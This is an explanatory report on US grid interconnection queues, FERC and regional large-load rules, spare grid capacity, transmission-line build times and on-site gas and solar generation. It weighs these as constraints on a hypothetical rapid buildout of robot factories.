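At the end of 2025, 2,061 GW of power plants and storage were waiting for permission to connect to the US grid, according to the July 2026 edition of *Queued Up*, as summarized by the American Public Power Association. That is more than one and a half times the capacity of all existing US power plants. The total was 10 percent lower than a year earlier and well below the 2023 peak of nearly 2,600 GW. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by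 the end of 2025, while 75 percent had been withdrawn.

Projects that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had typically applied well over three years earlier. The median time from application to operation was more than five years in the regions that publish the data. Plants completed in 2008 took 22 months, and those completed in 2015 took 36 months.

Dividing the backlog by yearly output gave a fair estimate of the wait for a gas turbine, but it greatly overstates the time projects spend in the interconnection queue because it ignores withdrawals. By Interconnection.fyi's count, about 50 GW of queued projects began operating in 2025 and another 733 GW withdrew, so withdrawals made up about 94 percent of the 783 GW that left the queue. Dividing the queue of about 2,000 GW by the 50 GW that began operating gives 40 years, but the average stay was a little under three years.

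It is not yet clear whether the process is getting faster. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that plants completed in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, compared with 5.5 for those completed in 2025. But Howland's *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform* (2026) reports that the trade group Advanced Energy United found no evidence that operators were processing requests faster. A plant that opened in early 2026 after a wait of 4.8 years must have applied in 2021, before the main federal reform, so its shorter wait is little evidence of how well the reform works. A better sign is that projects withdrawing in early 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months a year earlier, so developers seem to be learning sooner which projects are hopeless.

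### Cluster studies

The reform came from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission. Its Order No. 2023 took effect in most regions in 2024. It requires operators to study projects in groups, called clusters, and to divide the cost of shared upgrades among the projects that need them. For the three solar farms, the bills change as follows:

| Upgrade bill ($ million) | A | B | C |
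|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, all stay | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| One at a time, B withdraws | 0 | – | 60 |
| Cluster, all stay | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cluster, B withdraws | 30 | – | 30 |

Withdrawals still raise costs for the remaining projects, but C's bill rises by $10 million instead of $60 million. The order also makes speculation more expensive by requiring developers to pay larger deposits, control 90 percent of the land when they apply, and control all of it by the final study.

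FERC set deadlines as well. The application window lasts 45 days and the consultation period lasts 60. Engineers then have 150 days for the cluster study, another 150 if withdrawals force a restudy, and 90 to 180 days for the detailed design of the upgrades. The process should therefore take 11 to 14 months without a restudy, or 16 to 19 months with one. Operators that miss the deadlines face fines of $1,000 to $2,500 per working day, which is trivial compared with the cost of delaying a large power plant.

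### PJM and Texas

PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. In 2022 it stopped reviewing new applications to clear its backlog, and it did not resume until 2026. The country's seven regional operators dropped 460 GW from their queues between 2023 and 2026. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, names PJM's reforms among the main causes, along with those in California and New York. Some of that reduction was administrative. In spring 2026, for example, PJM removed 353 projects totaling 43 GW because their developers had not reapplied under the new rules. Applications in PJM's first new cycle then pushed the national queue back above 2,000 GW for a time, according to Interconnection.fyi, and it is too early to tell how well the new process handles them.

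PJM also has a fast track, approved by FERC in June 2026, for a limited number of plants that can add a lot of capacity quickly, according to Troutman Energy Report. Advanced Energy United (2026) complains that such fast tracks have mainly helped expensive fossil-fuel and other thermal plants.

Texas has its own grid operator, ERCOT, which is largely outside FERC's control and has long used a simpler method called "connect and manage". A new plant pays for its own connection but does not have to wait for upgrades to the wider network. If a line later reaches its limit, ERCOT orders some plants to reduce their output. This avoids the shared upgrade that caused the problems for the three solar farms.

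Rand and colleagues found that Texas projects took an average of 23 months to reach an agreement. Other regions offer a similar "energy-only" service, in which the grid carries a plant's power only when there is room, but requests for it took 35 months, compared with 36 for ordinary service. *Is Energy-Only Interconnection Working?* (Norris, Patino-Echeverri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Texas model has become central to debates about reform. The 35-month figure suggests that other regions would have to copy the whole Texas process to match its speed, because they already offer similar terms of service.

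Proposed plants in Texas are also more likely to be built. There, 22 percent of the capacity that applied to connect between 2000 and 2019 had begun operating by the end of 2024, the highest share of any region. The drawback is that a plant may connect quickly and then be unable to sell all its power. A government in a hurry would probably accept that, at least until the lines were so full that new plants added little usable power.

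### How a factory connects

A factory uses power instead of supplying it, so it does not join the queue for power plants. Its owner applies to the local utility, whose engineers run a similar power-flow study with the factory drawing power. They design a substation and any upgrades, and the owner signs a contract and often guarantees a minimum payment. State regulators oversee most of this. PJM has no queue for large customers, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). It relies on utilities to report expected new customers for its demand forecast, and a dozen did so in September 2026.

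No national data set like *Queued Up* exists for large loads, so the evidence on waits comes mainly from individual utilities. Dominion Energy serves northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In 2024, Dominion said new data centers drawing more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years to connect. In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers around Columbus because its transmission lines there were full, and the pause lasted more than two years.

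Some requests to connect large data centers are also speculative. AEP Ohio ended its pause in 2025 with a new rule that large data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, which means more than half of the apparent demand had come from customers who would not make that commitment.

Texas passed a law with a similar purpose, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It requires new customers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the study, show that they control the site, provide financial security and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. Those that connect after 2025 also need equipment that allows them to be cut off in an emergency. By the end of 2025, ERCOT had more than 200 GW of large-load requests, over twice the highest demand its grid had ever served,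 and needed a way to identify the serious ones.

A robot assembly plant might be too small for any of these rules to apply. By the earlier estimates, making 12 million robots a year takes 0.4 to 4.5 GW of electricity, including producing their materials. A plant with the capacity of Figure's first production line, 12,000 robots a year, would account for a thousandth of that, or 0.4 to 4.5 MW, which many existing industrial sites could supply. A planner could spread assembly over hundreds of such sites and use the large-load process only for the smelters, steel mills and battery plants that need hundreds of megawatts each.

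### The federal large-load rules

In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked FERC to consider standard national procedures for connecting large loads to the transmission system. FERC took a slower route and, on June 18, 2026, ordered regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose changes. The law firm Willkie, in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), explains that this approach lets each operator write its own rules and limits the risk of lawsuits. Sorg and Paullin, in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026), judged that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

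In the PJM version of its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kV. FERC wanted PJM to address how such customers apply, how engineers study them and who pays for upgrades. It also asked about new services for customers willing to use less power at certain times.

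PJM had proposed to cut power to large loads that did not arrange for matching new power plants. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC rejected most of the proposal in October because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. On November 16, PJM and other operators filed new proposals. Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five operators proposed five different plans.

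PJM wants to study power plants and large loads together and finish in one year instead of two, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Studying them together makes technical sense, because a new plant beside a new factory may need fewer upgrades than either would alone. But Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, writing for a group of corporate electricity buyers, argues that the combined process would slow both down, because one delayed or canceled data center could affect the studies of many power plants. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. As of early December 2026, the effort had not produced a national rule.

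The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid from Oklahoma to North Dakota, has moved faster. In January 2026, FERC approved SPP's special process for studying large loads, and SPP aims to complete the studies in about 90 days. In June, FERC acted on a second SPP service, for large loads that accept conditions on when they can draw power.

### Spare capacity on the existing grid

Services of this kind matter because much of the grid's capacity is unused most of the time. Utilities build enough power plants for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and on average Americans use only a little over half of what the system can deliver. A new customer who uses less during those few peak hours might not need any new power plants.

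In February 2025, Tyler Norris and three colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load could fit in this way, in *Rethinking Load Growth*. They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regional grids, which together account for about 95 percent of US peak demand. To each grid they added a constant new load, L. They assumed that the grid could always serve as much as its highest past demand for the season, S. If ordinary demand in some hour is D, the new load must give up

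C = max(0, D + L − S)

They summed C over every hour of the year and divided the total by the energy the new load would have used without cutbacks. They then raised L until this share reached a chosen limit.

| Share of its yearly energy the new load gives up | New load the grids could serve | Hours a year with some cutback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

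Giving up 0.25 percent of a year's energy is the same as shutting down completely for 22 hours. Spread over 85 hours, that is an average reduction of about a quarter. A typical cutback lasted about two hours.

These amounts are large compared with the needs of a robot buildout. Twelve million robots in the high case would need 21 GW, and a second copy of US industry using the same processes would need about 114 GW. If the Duke estimate is right, existing US power plants could supply the first year or two of a fairly rapid expansion by running for more hours and burning more fuel.

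The most serious objection is that local lines may not be able to deliver the spare power. The Duke team acknowledges that it did not model transmission limits, so its method treats each region as if power could flow freely to any point in it. A region with 18 GW to spare may not have one substation that can supply another 500 MW. However flexible a factory is, it still needs a power-flow study for its own site, and it may need a new substation and transformers.

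The method also assumes that the power plants that met record demand are always available. Operators shut many plants for maintenance in spring and fall, when demand is low, and plants tend to break down in extreme cold. Both would reduce the real spare capacity, although operators could reschedule some of the maintenance.

Data center developers want the same capacity. At the 0.5 percent limit, the Duke team found room for 18 GW in PJM's region. In a forecast cited by FERC, PJM expects data centers to add 30 GW to peak demand between 2024 and 2030. If the robot buildout begins in 2028 or later, data centers may already have used most of the spare capacity in the regions developers prefer. The government could then give robot factories priority, but that would take power from the data centers running the AI.

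### Could a robot factory pause?

Data centers can draw less power from the grid by postponing some computing, moving it elsewhere or starting their backup generators. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI processors by a quarter for three hours while keeping the most urgent jobs running. Savalia (2026) predicts in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives* that customers who can do this will get power sooner.

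A robot assembly plant could probably do it at least as easily. If it stopped completely in all 85 hours of the 0.25 percent case, it would lose 1 percent of its yearly output. If it waited an extra year for an unrestricted connection, it would lose the whole year's output. Most factory owners would readily accept the interruptions to connect a year sooner, especially in an arms race.

The robots' own batteries could also store about 28 gigawatt-hours, assuming twelve million robots with 2.3 kWh each. If the average battery were half full when a cutback began, the fleet could keep working without charging for 2.3 hours in the high case or almost six in the low case. That covers a typical cutback, though not a long cold spell. The data centers that control the robots would still need power.

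Heavy industries vary more in how well they tolerate power cuts. A steel mill with an electric arc furnace can delay its next batch, and some Texas mills already earn money by shutting down when power is scarce. An aluminum smelter can reduce its power use for a short time, but the metal begins to freeze in its cells after several hours without electricity. Chip factories are the least tolerant, because even a brief interruption can ruin the wafers in process. A planner could have the steel mills and assembly plants use less power during shortages and reserve uninterrupted power for the smelters and chip factories.

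### Time spent on studies and time spent building

The wait for a new plant has two parts. The first, from the application to connect to the connection agreement, consists mostly of studies, restudies and waiting for them. The second, from the agreement to operation, includes building the plant and the grid upgrades it requires.

| Period | Time |
|---|---|
| Application to agreement, agreements signed in 2025 | median well over 3 years |
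| The same step in Texas | average 23 months |
| The same step under FERC's deadlines | 11–19 months |
| Agreement to operation, plants completed in 2007 | median 11 months |
| Agreement to operation, plants completed in 2015 | median 19 months |
| Agreement to operation, plants completed in 2024 | median 35 months |

Much of the first part of the wait is due to procedure. Rand and colleagues found that plants of 5 to 20 MW reached an agreement in a median of 18 months and larger ones in about 30. Above 20 MW, size made almost no difference, so a 50 MW plant waited about as long as a 500 MW one. Federal rules switch from a simpler procedure to a longer one at 20 MW, although a plant's physical effects on the grid do not jump at that size.

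A modern computer can solve one power-flow case for a large regional grid in seconds, so even tens of thousands of cases need not take long. Engineers spend much more time assembling the computer model, correcting errors in developers' data, choosing upgrades, and starting again when a developer withdraws.

Automation can speed up much of this work. In the most striking public test, a program called SUGAR, from Pearl Street Technologies, reproduced the first phase of a study by MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest. That phase, which covered projects that applied in 2021, had taken nearly two years. SUGAR took ten days, making it about 70 times faster. The comparison overstates the time saved, because the program worked from data that people had already collected and its users knew what the answer should be. But it suggests that engineering analysis accounts for little of the delay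 if operators use good tools. In 2025, SPP and the manufacturer Hitachi announced a project that aims to cut the time for study analysis by 80 percent.

The American Public Power Association also reports that many grid operators are adopting automation and AI for these studies. Even with perfect software, developers would need time to read the results and decide whether to stay in the queue, and each round of withdrawals would require a new run of the study. If each run took days, several rounds might fit into two or three months. A single planner that owned all the projects could avoid withdrawals, because it would have no reason to apply to connect plants it didn't intend to build.

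The second part of the wait, after a project signs its connection agreement, is harder to shorten and has roughly tripled since 2007. It includes more than construction. Solar plants in California often took over four years after signing, and Rand and colleagues attribute these especially long delays largely to permits, finding a buyer for the power and waiting for transmission lines. At the end of 2025, 536 GW, more than a quarter of the capacity in US queues, already had a draft or signed agreement. That is over ten times the capacity that came online from the queue that year, so something other than the agreement is now holding up many projects.

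If studies took three months instead of three years, a plant that now takes a little over five years would take about two and a half. A developer could save more time by ordering equipment during the studies, at the risk of having to resell it. The grid upgrades would still need breakers and transformers from factories with two- to three-year backlogs. If the studies showed that a new long-distance line was needed, it would usually take longer to build than everything else.

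## How long transmission lines take to build

A long high-voltage line in the United States usually takes 10 to 20 years from first proposal to full operation, but crews can build one in about two. The rest of the time goes mostly to choosing a route, acquiring land, getting permits and finding customers. China has completed much longer lines two to four years after approving them. Placing factories near power plants could delay a robot buildout's need for long lines, and US utilities can finish lines of 10 to 30 miles in about two years.

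### From proposal to operation

Engineers first compare possible routes and voltages, and regulators or customers agree on who will pay. The developer then negotiates for a right-of-way, the strip of land on which it may build and maintain the line. If a private owner refuses, most states can force a sale at a fair price. Each state along the route usually has to approve the line, and if the line crosses federal land, an agency must also study the line's environmental effects.

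Engineers then design each tower for its position, and the developer orders towers, conductors (the wires), insulators and substation equipment. Crews clear access roads, pour foundations, raise the towers and pull the conductors into place. Finally, they energize the line in steps and test the equipment that protects it.

| Stage | Typical time for a long US line |
|---|---|
| Planning and agreement on who pays | 1–3 years |
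| Route and land rights | 2–5 years |
| Permits | 3–10 years |
| Detailed design and procurement | 1.5–3 years, or more for direct current |
| Construction | 1.5–3 years |
| Energizing and tests | weeks, or up to a year for direct current |

These ranges are rough, and the stages overlap. Developers often negotiate for land while they wait for permits, but they rarely place the largest orders until the permits look secure.

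### SunZia and two shorter lines

SunZia is a 552-mile direct-current line that can carry 3,000 MW from wind farms in New Mexico to Arizona. The dates below come mainly from SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026) and the Bureau of Land Management's *SunZia Frequently Asked Questions for Record of Decision Notice of Availability* (2023). The bureau manages the federal land under about a third of the route.

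| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | A developer begins planning |
| 2009 | Federal environmental review begins |
| January 2015 | The bureau approves the route |
| September 2016 | The developer receives its right-of-way on federal land |
| 2018 | New Mexico's regulators reject the route |
| March 2020 | The developer asks to move part of the line |
| July 2022 | The developer announces a switch from alternating to direct current |
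| May 2023 | The bureau approves the changes |
| September 2023 | Construction begins |
| 2025 | Engineers energize the line |
| June 2026 | The line and wind farms are fully operational |

Pattern Energy, the project's owner, gives the last date in *SunZia comes online, transforming power delivery in the United States* (2026). Field construction took only two of the 20 years from first planning to full operation, or 10 percent. Including the tests raises the share to 14 percent.

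Developing and permitting the route of the SunZia transmission line took 17 years, and designing and building the line took six, according to *SunZia wind and transmission project brings sustainable power to southwest US* (Parent, Symank and Bond, 2025), written by three engineers whose firms designed parts of the project. The two periods overlapped because design began before the last permits arrived, so the whole project took less than 23 years.

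Official delay accounts for only part of the 17 years. The developer had federal approval by 2015, but according to Bloomberg Law's *SunZia Project Shows Bottleneck Risk in US Clean Energy Shift*, an interstate power line also needs the states' consent, unlike an interstate gas pipeline. The developer also needed customers and financing, and it changed its planned route. The first route would have required burying about five miles of line near the White Sands Missile Range, and the new one avoided the military's training area. The bureau took over three years to approve the changes, even though they affected only part of the route.

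*Fewer New Miles* (Shreve, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) describes two shorter lines that followed a similar pattern. California's grid operator approved Ten West Link, a line to Arizona, in its 2013–2014 plan. Construction began in January 2023 and took about a year and a half. The Midwest's grid operator, MISO, approved Cardinal–Hickory Creek, between Iowa and Wisconsin, in 2011. Construction started in 2021, but a lawsuit over a wildlife refuge delayed the last section.

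| Line | Length and voltage | Proposal or planning approval to operation | Construction | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunZia | 552 miles, 525 kV | 20 years | 2 years | 10% |
| Ten West Link | 125 miles, 500 kV | 10 years | 1.5 years | 15% |
| Cardinal–Hickory Creek | 102 miles, 345 kV | 13 years | over 3 years, with legal delays | about 25% |

Construction can also go badly. Southern California Edison took almost nine years, from 2008 to 2016, to build the 173-mile Tehachapi project through mountains and suburbs near Los Angeles. Regulators ordered the company to bury one section after it had put up towers there.

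Short lines are much quicker to build. Planners approved five lines of 13 to 33 miles in 2022, and utilities finished all of them in 2024. One of them, 13 miles long, serves a $4 billion battery factory in Ohio and other new industry nearby. Each line lay within one state and one utility's territory, so there was little argument over who should approve or pay for it. A large robot factory would most likely need this kind of line.

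Canary Media's *The US is bad at building big power lines. That might change* reports that new federal permitting reforms could cut years off the development of long lines. The reforms are too recent for any long line to have gone through the whole process under them.

### How many miles the United States builds

The United States completed nearly 4,000 miles of new line at 345 kV and above in 2013, but only 888 miles in 2024. The 2024 figure is from Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025) and corrects the 322 miles reported by Shreve and colleagues, after FERC revised its data. FERC figures reported by Utility Dive (2026) show 373 miles completed in the first 11 months of 2025, compared with about 900 in the same months of 2024. One project can change a year's total substantially, since SunZia alone is longer than all the line completed in those 11 months of 2025. Shreve and colleagues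 calculate that meeting the country's needs through 2050 would take roughly 5,000 miles a year.

These figures leave out most of line crews' work. The U.S. Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) also counts rebuilt and upgraded lines and voltages down to 69 kV. It finds that the industry energized 85,000 circuit-miles between 2016 and 2024, or about 9,400 a year. (A mile of towers with two circuits counts as two circuit-miles.) Only 4 percent of this was at 500 kV or above. FERC's *2025 State of the Markets* (2026) reports over 7,000 circuit-miles for 2025, about 3,000 of them at around 138 kV.

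The country therefore has many more line workers than one would guess from its few new long-distance lines. If a mile of 500 kV line takes as much labor as three miles of the average project, a government that moved a third of the workforce to long lines could build about 1,000 miles of them a year, almost twice the length of SunZia. But it would have to postpone repairs and smaller projects, some of which connect new factories.

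### Texas and China

Texas planned a network of transmission lines before companies had built most of the wind farms it would serve. A 2005 law told state regulators to choose zones with strong wind and plan lines to reach them. The regulators chose the network in 2008 and assigned its lines to companies in 2009. They then had about six months to rule on each proposed route. By the end of 2013, the companies had completed almost all of the roughly 3,600 circuit-miles, for about $7 billion.

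All customers on the Texas grid shared the cost, so no developer had to sign up wind farms before building. The lines also stayed within one state and crossed mostly private land, so they avoided the interstate and federal approvals that delayed SunZia.

China's ultra-high-voltage lines, which run at 800 kV or more for direct current, are longer and carry more power. The Changji–Guquan line carries up to 12 GW from the far northwest to eastern China, four times SunZia's capacity. The Qinghai–Henan line can carry 8 GW.

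| Project | Length | Voltage | Planning and approval | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunZia | 552 miles | 525 kV DC | 17 years | 2 years, then tests |
| Texas wind lines | about 3,600 circuit-miles | 345 kV AC | about 5 years | 3–4 years for the network |
| Changji–Guquan | about 2,050 miles | 1,100 kV DC | perhaps 2–3 years | 3 years, then tests |
| Qinghai–Henan | about 980 miles | 800 kV DC | perhaps 1–2 years | about 2 years |

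The Chinese approval times are rough estimates. Official accounts usually count from the central government's approval of a line, which comes after surveys and agreements with the provinces. The government approved Changji–Guquan in December 2015, and the line entered full operation in September 2019. It approved Qinghai–Henan in October 2018, and both halves of that line were running by the end of 2020.

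State Grid, the state-owned company that built both lines, also operates most of the country's grid. It can decide to build a line, reserve factory capacity and assign contractors without first finding a customer for every megawatt. The central government can also overrule a province that objects. But a line built this quickly can be finished before the power plants meant to supply it. Qinghai–Henan ran well below its capacity at first because too few plants were ready.

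A line's length seems to have surprisingly little effect on how long it takes to build. Changji–Guquan is almost four times as long as SunZia, but the field work took only about 50 percent longer. Contractors can build many sections at once, so a line twice as long needs roughly twice the workers and materials but not twice the time. The finishing date depends on the slowest section or the converter stations, whichever takes longer.

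### Limits on construction

SunZia has nearly 2,200 towers and poles, so its builders had to complete about three a day for two years. They divided the work into three fronts, each with its own crews and storage yards. More crews could have opened more fronts, but line workers usually train for about four years, and the work is dangerous for beginners. Some tasks also have to wait for others. Concrete foundations need days or weeks to harden before they can bear a tower, and crews can't pull a conductor past a missing tower.

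Raw materials for transmission lines are easier to get than finished parts. Parent and colleagues put each of SunZia's two conductor bundles at 7.5 pounds per foot. Over the line's 552 miles, the two bundles weigh about 20,000 metric tons, less than 0.03 percent of the world's yearly aluminum output. For the finished parts, SunZia's engineers built and tested prototypes of the lattice towers before ordering the rest, and sent custom insulators to laboratories in Europe and North America. Some steel poles were so large that the factories' equipment limited the size of their sections.

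Terrain also affects construction speed. Crews could reach parts of SunZia's route only by helicopter. Texas benefited from flat plains, which need less surveying and less varied foundations than mountains. Bad weather can stop helicopters and cranes.

Connecting a new line often requires switching off an existing one. Crews may need an outage to tie the new line into a substation, string it over another circuit or replace towers that already carry a line. The approved route for SunZia shares structures with existing lines for 26 miles. Grid operators usually allow such outages in spring or fall, when demand is low, so a crew that misses its window may have to wait months. A government could shorten that wait by accepting a higher risk of blackouts or paying for a temporary bypass.

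### Converter stations

Long alternating-current lines lose part of their capacity to the current that charges and discharges the line as the voltage reverses. This current heats the wires without delivering useful power. Direct current avoids this and needs two sets of conductors instead of three. But power plants and factories mostly use alternating current, so a direct-current line needs a converter station at each end.

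A modern converter station contains thousands of electronic switches that convert between alternating and direct current. SunZia's eastern station also has to produce the steady 60-hertz voltage that the wind farms follow, because no other grid supplies it. If the line suddenly stops carrying power, large resistors burn off the energy still coming from the turbines. Engineers have to test all of this with real equipment, which helps explain why SunZia took until 2026 to reach full operation.

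Each converter station for a high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) line can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova dominate the market outside China. European grid operators have reserved much of these manufacturers' output into the early 2030s for offshore wind and long-distance lines. In 2023 the grid operator TenneT ordered more than ten 2 GW HVDC systems within a few months. The stations also need specialized transformers, which take up space in factories that already have long queues of orders.

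SunZia's builders energized the line about three years after the developer announced the switch to direct current. A buyer who ordered direct-current equipment today could wait considerably longer. China has its own suppliers, but American utilities may have trouble using them. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission* reports that the industry is worried about the cost and practicality of a new US ban on foreign grid components.

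A planner could avoid converters by using alternating current, as Texas did, but would need more lines to carry the same power. Alternating current would also make it easier to serve factories along the route, because each connection to a direct-current line needs another converter.

### More power over existing routes

Utilities can often increase a line's capacity without acquiring a new route. Replacing the conductors gives the largest gain. Ordinary conductors, which have aluminum strands around a steel core, sag as they heat up. Composite-core conductors sag less, so they can run hotter and carry up to about twice the current on the same towers. Between about 2012 and 2015, American Electric Power replaced the conductors on roughly 240 circuit-miles of 345 kV line in South Texas while keeping the lines in service. Most projects are smaller and take one to three years.

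Sensors and weather forecasts can also show when a line has room for more power. Its conductor stays at a constant temperature when heat from the current and the sun equals the heat lost to the air:

I²r + S = W + E

Here I is the current, r the conductor's resistance per meter, S the heat from sunlight, W the heat carried away by wind and E the heat radiated away. The highest safe current is therefore

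I = √((W + E − S)/r)

with W, E and S taken at the highest safe temperature. Utilities traditionally assume a hot, sunny day with almost no wind. Suppose that on such a day W is 80 watts per meter, E is 20 and S is 15. If the wind doubles from a very low speed, W rises by about 45 percent, to 116. The net cooling goes from 85 watts to 121, and the line can carry 19 percent more current.

Field results are similar. In an early trial by the Texas utility Oncor, real-time ratings were typically 6 to 14 percent higher than ratings that already allowed for air temperature. The Pennsylvania utility PPL gained around 20 percent on some of its lines, with sensors that took less than a year to install. The gain is smallest on hot, still afternoons, when extra capacity is often most needed, so a factory that can pause for a few hours could make better use of it.

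A third method changes the path that power takes. Power splits equally between two parallel lines that resist its flow equally, even if one can carry 500 MW and the other 1,000 MW. Together they can carry only 1,000 MW before the smaller one overloads. A device that shifts power from the smaller line to the larger one can raise the total to 1,500 MW. In northern England, National Grid installed such devices on five circuits in about a year and gained roughly 1.5 GW of network capacity.

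None of these methods can replace every new line. Heat usually limits how much power lines shorter than about 50 miles can carry. On longer lines, falling voltage or the risk that generators fall out of sync often sets a lower limit, so new conductors help much less. Old breakers or transformers at the ends of a line may also need replacing before it can carry more.

The potential gain is still large compared with the first robots' needs. In September 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy selected 31 projects to replace conductors or rebuild lines along more than 1,500 miles and to use sensors, power-flow devices and similar equipment along nearly 21,000 miles. It expects the projects to make more than 23 GW of additional electricity available, at a total cost of $5.25 billion. Twelve million robots would need 21 GW in the high case. But the 23 GW is a forecast, and utilities will want much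 of it for data centers and other customers.

### When a robot buildout would need long lines

Converted factories already have grid connections, and a planner can put new factories near power plants. FERC (2026) expects large customers located beside generators to be able to start sooner and to need fewer grid upgrades. Building near a power plant saves only the cost and delay of transmission. Existing power plants usually have customers, so a factory that takes a plant's output leaves someone else short unless the plant has power to spare.

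Heavy industry can also build near its power source and ship its products instead of transmitting the electricity. Smelting a ton of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a train carrying 10,000 tons holds metal that took 140 gigawatt-hours to smelt. SunZia would need almost two days at full power to carry that much electricity. Aluminum companies have long built smelters near hydroelectric dams for this reason. For factories that run on gas, a pipeline can replace the power line. US companies completed 530 miles of large gas pipelines in 2024, and FERC can approve an interstate pipeline's whole route, which makes approval more predictable.

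If a planner chose distant sites, the high case for twelve million robots would require seven lines of SunZia's capacity, all running at full load. Doubling world industry would require almost 380 such lines in the low case. Even if governments approved every route immediately, construction and testing would take two to four years. That is too slow for an economy that doubles every year, because it would grow four- to sixteenfold before the first lines entered service.

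Solar power might let the buildout grow for years without such lines. The special economic zones might add 200 GW of load in their fifth year. Supplying it would take about 800 GW of solar panels, covering very roughly 7,500 square miles, a little less than the area of New Jersey. A square of that size would be less than 90 miles on a side, so factories spread among the panels would be within a few tens of miles of their power. The factories would still need water, railways, and batteries for the night.

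Long lines become more useful if the government wants to keep factories in established industrial regions, where the workers, ports and suppliers are. They also let regions share power when one is cloudy and another is clear. A planner could use extra solar panels, batteries or gas plants instead, but each has its own supply chain.

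## Generating power on site, and whether shortages stopped the data centers

Data center developers who can't wait for grid power build their own power plants. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site generation at AI data centers, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. They expect on-site plants to supply about 3 GW of US computing capacity by the end of 2026. Shortages of power and equipment have delayed many data centers and raised their costs, but total computing capacity has kept growing fast. Robot factories could use the same on-site generation equipment.

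### Smaller gas-fired generators

Most on-site plants burn gas in machines much smaller than a power station's heavy-duty turbines. Aeroderivative turbines, which are derived from jet engines, produce 30 to 115 MW. Some of the smallest come on trailers, so a developer who finds one to rent can have power in weeks. New turbines are much harder to get, and Holbrook and colleagues put the first open slots past 2030. Some buyers therefore pay to take over someone else's place in line. In the clearest public example, a buyer paid 16 percent more than the factory price for a slot, or 46 percent more with all costs included.

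Developers can also avoid the queue for new equipment by buying refurbished machines. EconoTimes reports that the supplier PROENERGY announced in April 2026 that it would deliver 13 generator sets of 50 MW each to the developer Crusoe by summer 2027. Each set contains an overhauled aircraft-engine core. The deal would supply 650 MW in about 15 months, but such deals depend on how many old engines airlines retire.

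Piston engines have become the most popular choice. They work like truck engines, and each produces between 0.5 and 20 MW. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Utilities buy few piston engines, so AI companies face less competition for them, and manufacturers are expanding quickly. INNIO, which makes the Shackelford engines, expects to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW in 2030. That is growth of 23 percent a year, about twice the rate BloombergNEF expects for gas turbines. Holbrook and colleagues now count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders for data centers, up from 12 a year earlier.

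A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, and emits very little of the pollution that complicates air permits. Bloom Energy has nearly all the data center orders for fuel cells, about 3.8 GW. It planned to be making roughly 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. At that rate its backlog would take about two years to clear, although it has filled small orders in months. Fuel cells respond slowly to sudden changes in load, so Bloom adds supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it almost instantly. A 2.45 GW plant that Oracle plans in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW.

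Some developers have turned to an older technology that uses a gas-fired boiler to make steam for a turbine. Robb (2026), in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*, attributes this to the long wait for gas turbines, with orders now facing delivery in 2032. In late 2025, the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox took an order for four such 300 MW units for a data center, with first power due in 2028. These plants burn far more fuel than combined-cycle plants to generate the same amount of electricity.

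The costs and most of the times in the table below are rough estimates. The solar figures come from the design worked out later in this section, and the solar cost is per kilowatt of steady load.

| Option | Unit size | Order to power | Cost per kW | Gas for 1 GW (million cubic feet a day) | Factory output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New aeroderivative turbines | 30–115 MW | 4 years or more for many models | $1,500–2,000 | 220 | part of the 67 GW a year for all gas turbines |
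| Refurbished turbines | about 50 MW | 1.5–2 years | $1,200–1,800 | 220 | depends on retired engines |
| Piston engines | 0.5–20 MW | 1–2.5 years | $1,500–2,000 | 200 | 3.5 GW at INNIO in 2025 |
| Fuel cells | about 0.3 MW | months to 2 years | $3,000–4,000 | 160 | about 2 GW a year at Bloom |
| Boilers with steam turbines | up to 300 MW | 2–3 years | $1,500–2,500 | 240 | no public total |
| Solar with batteries | any size | 1–2 years | $6,600–11,300 | very little | about 1,200 GW of panels and 3,500 GWh of cells a year |

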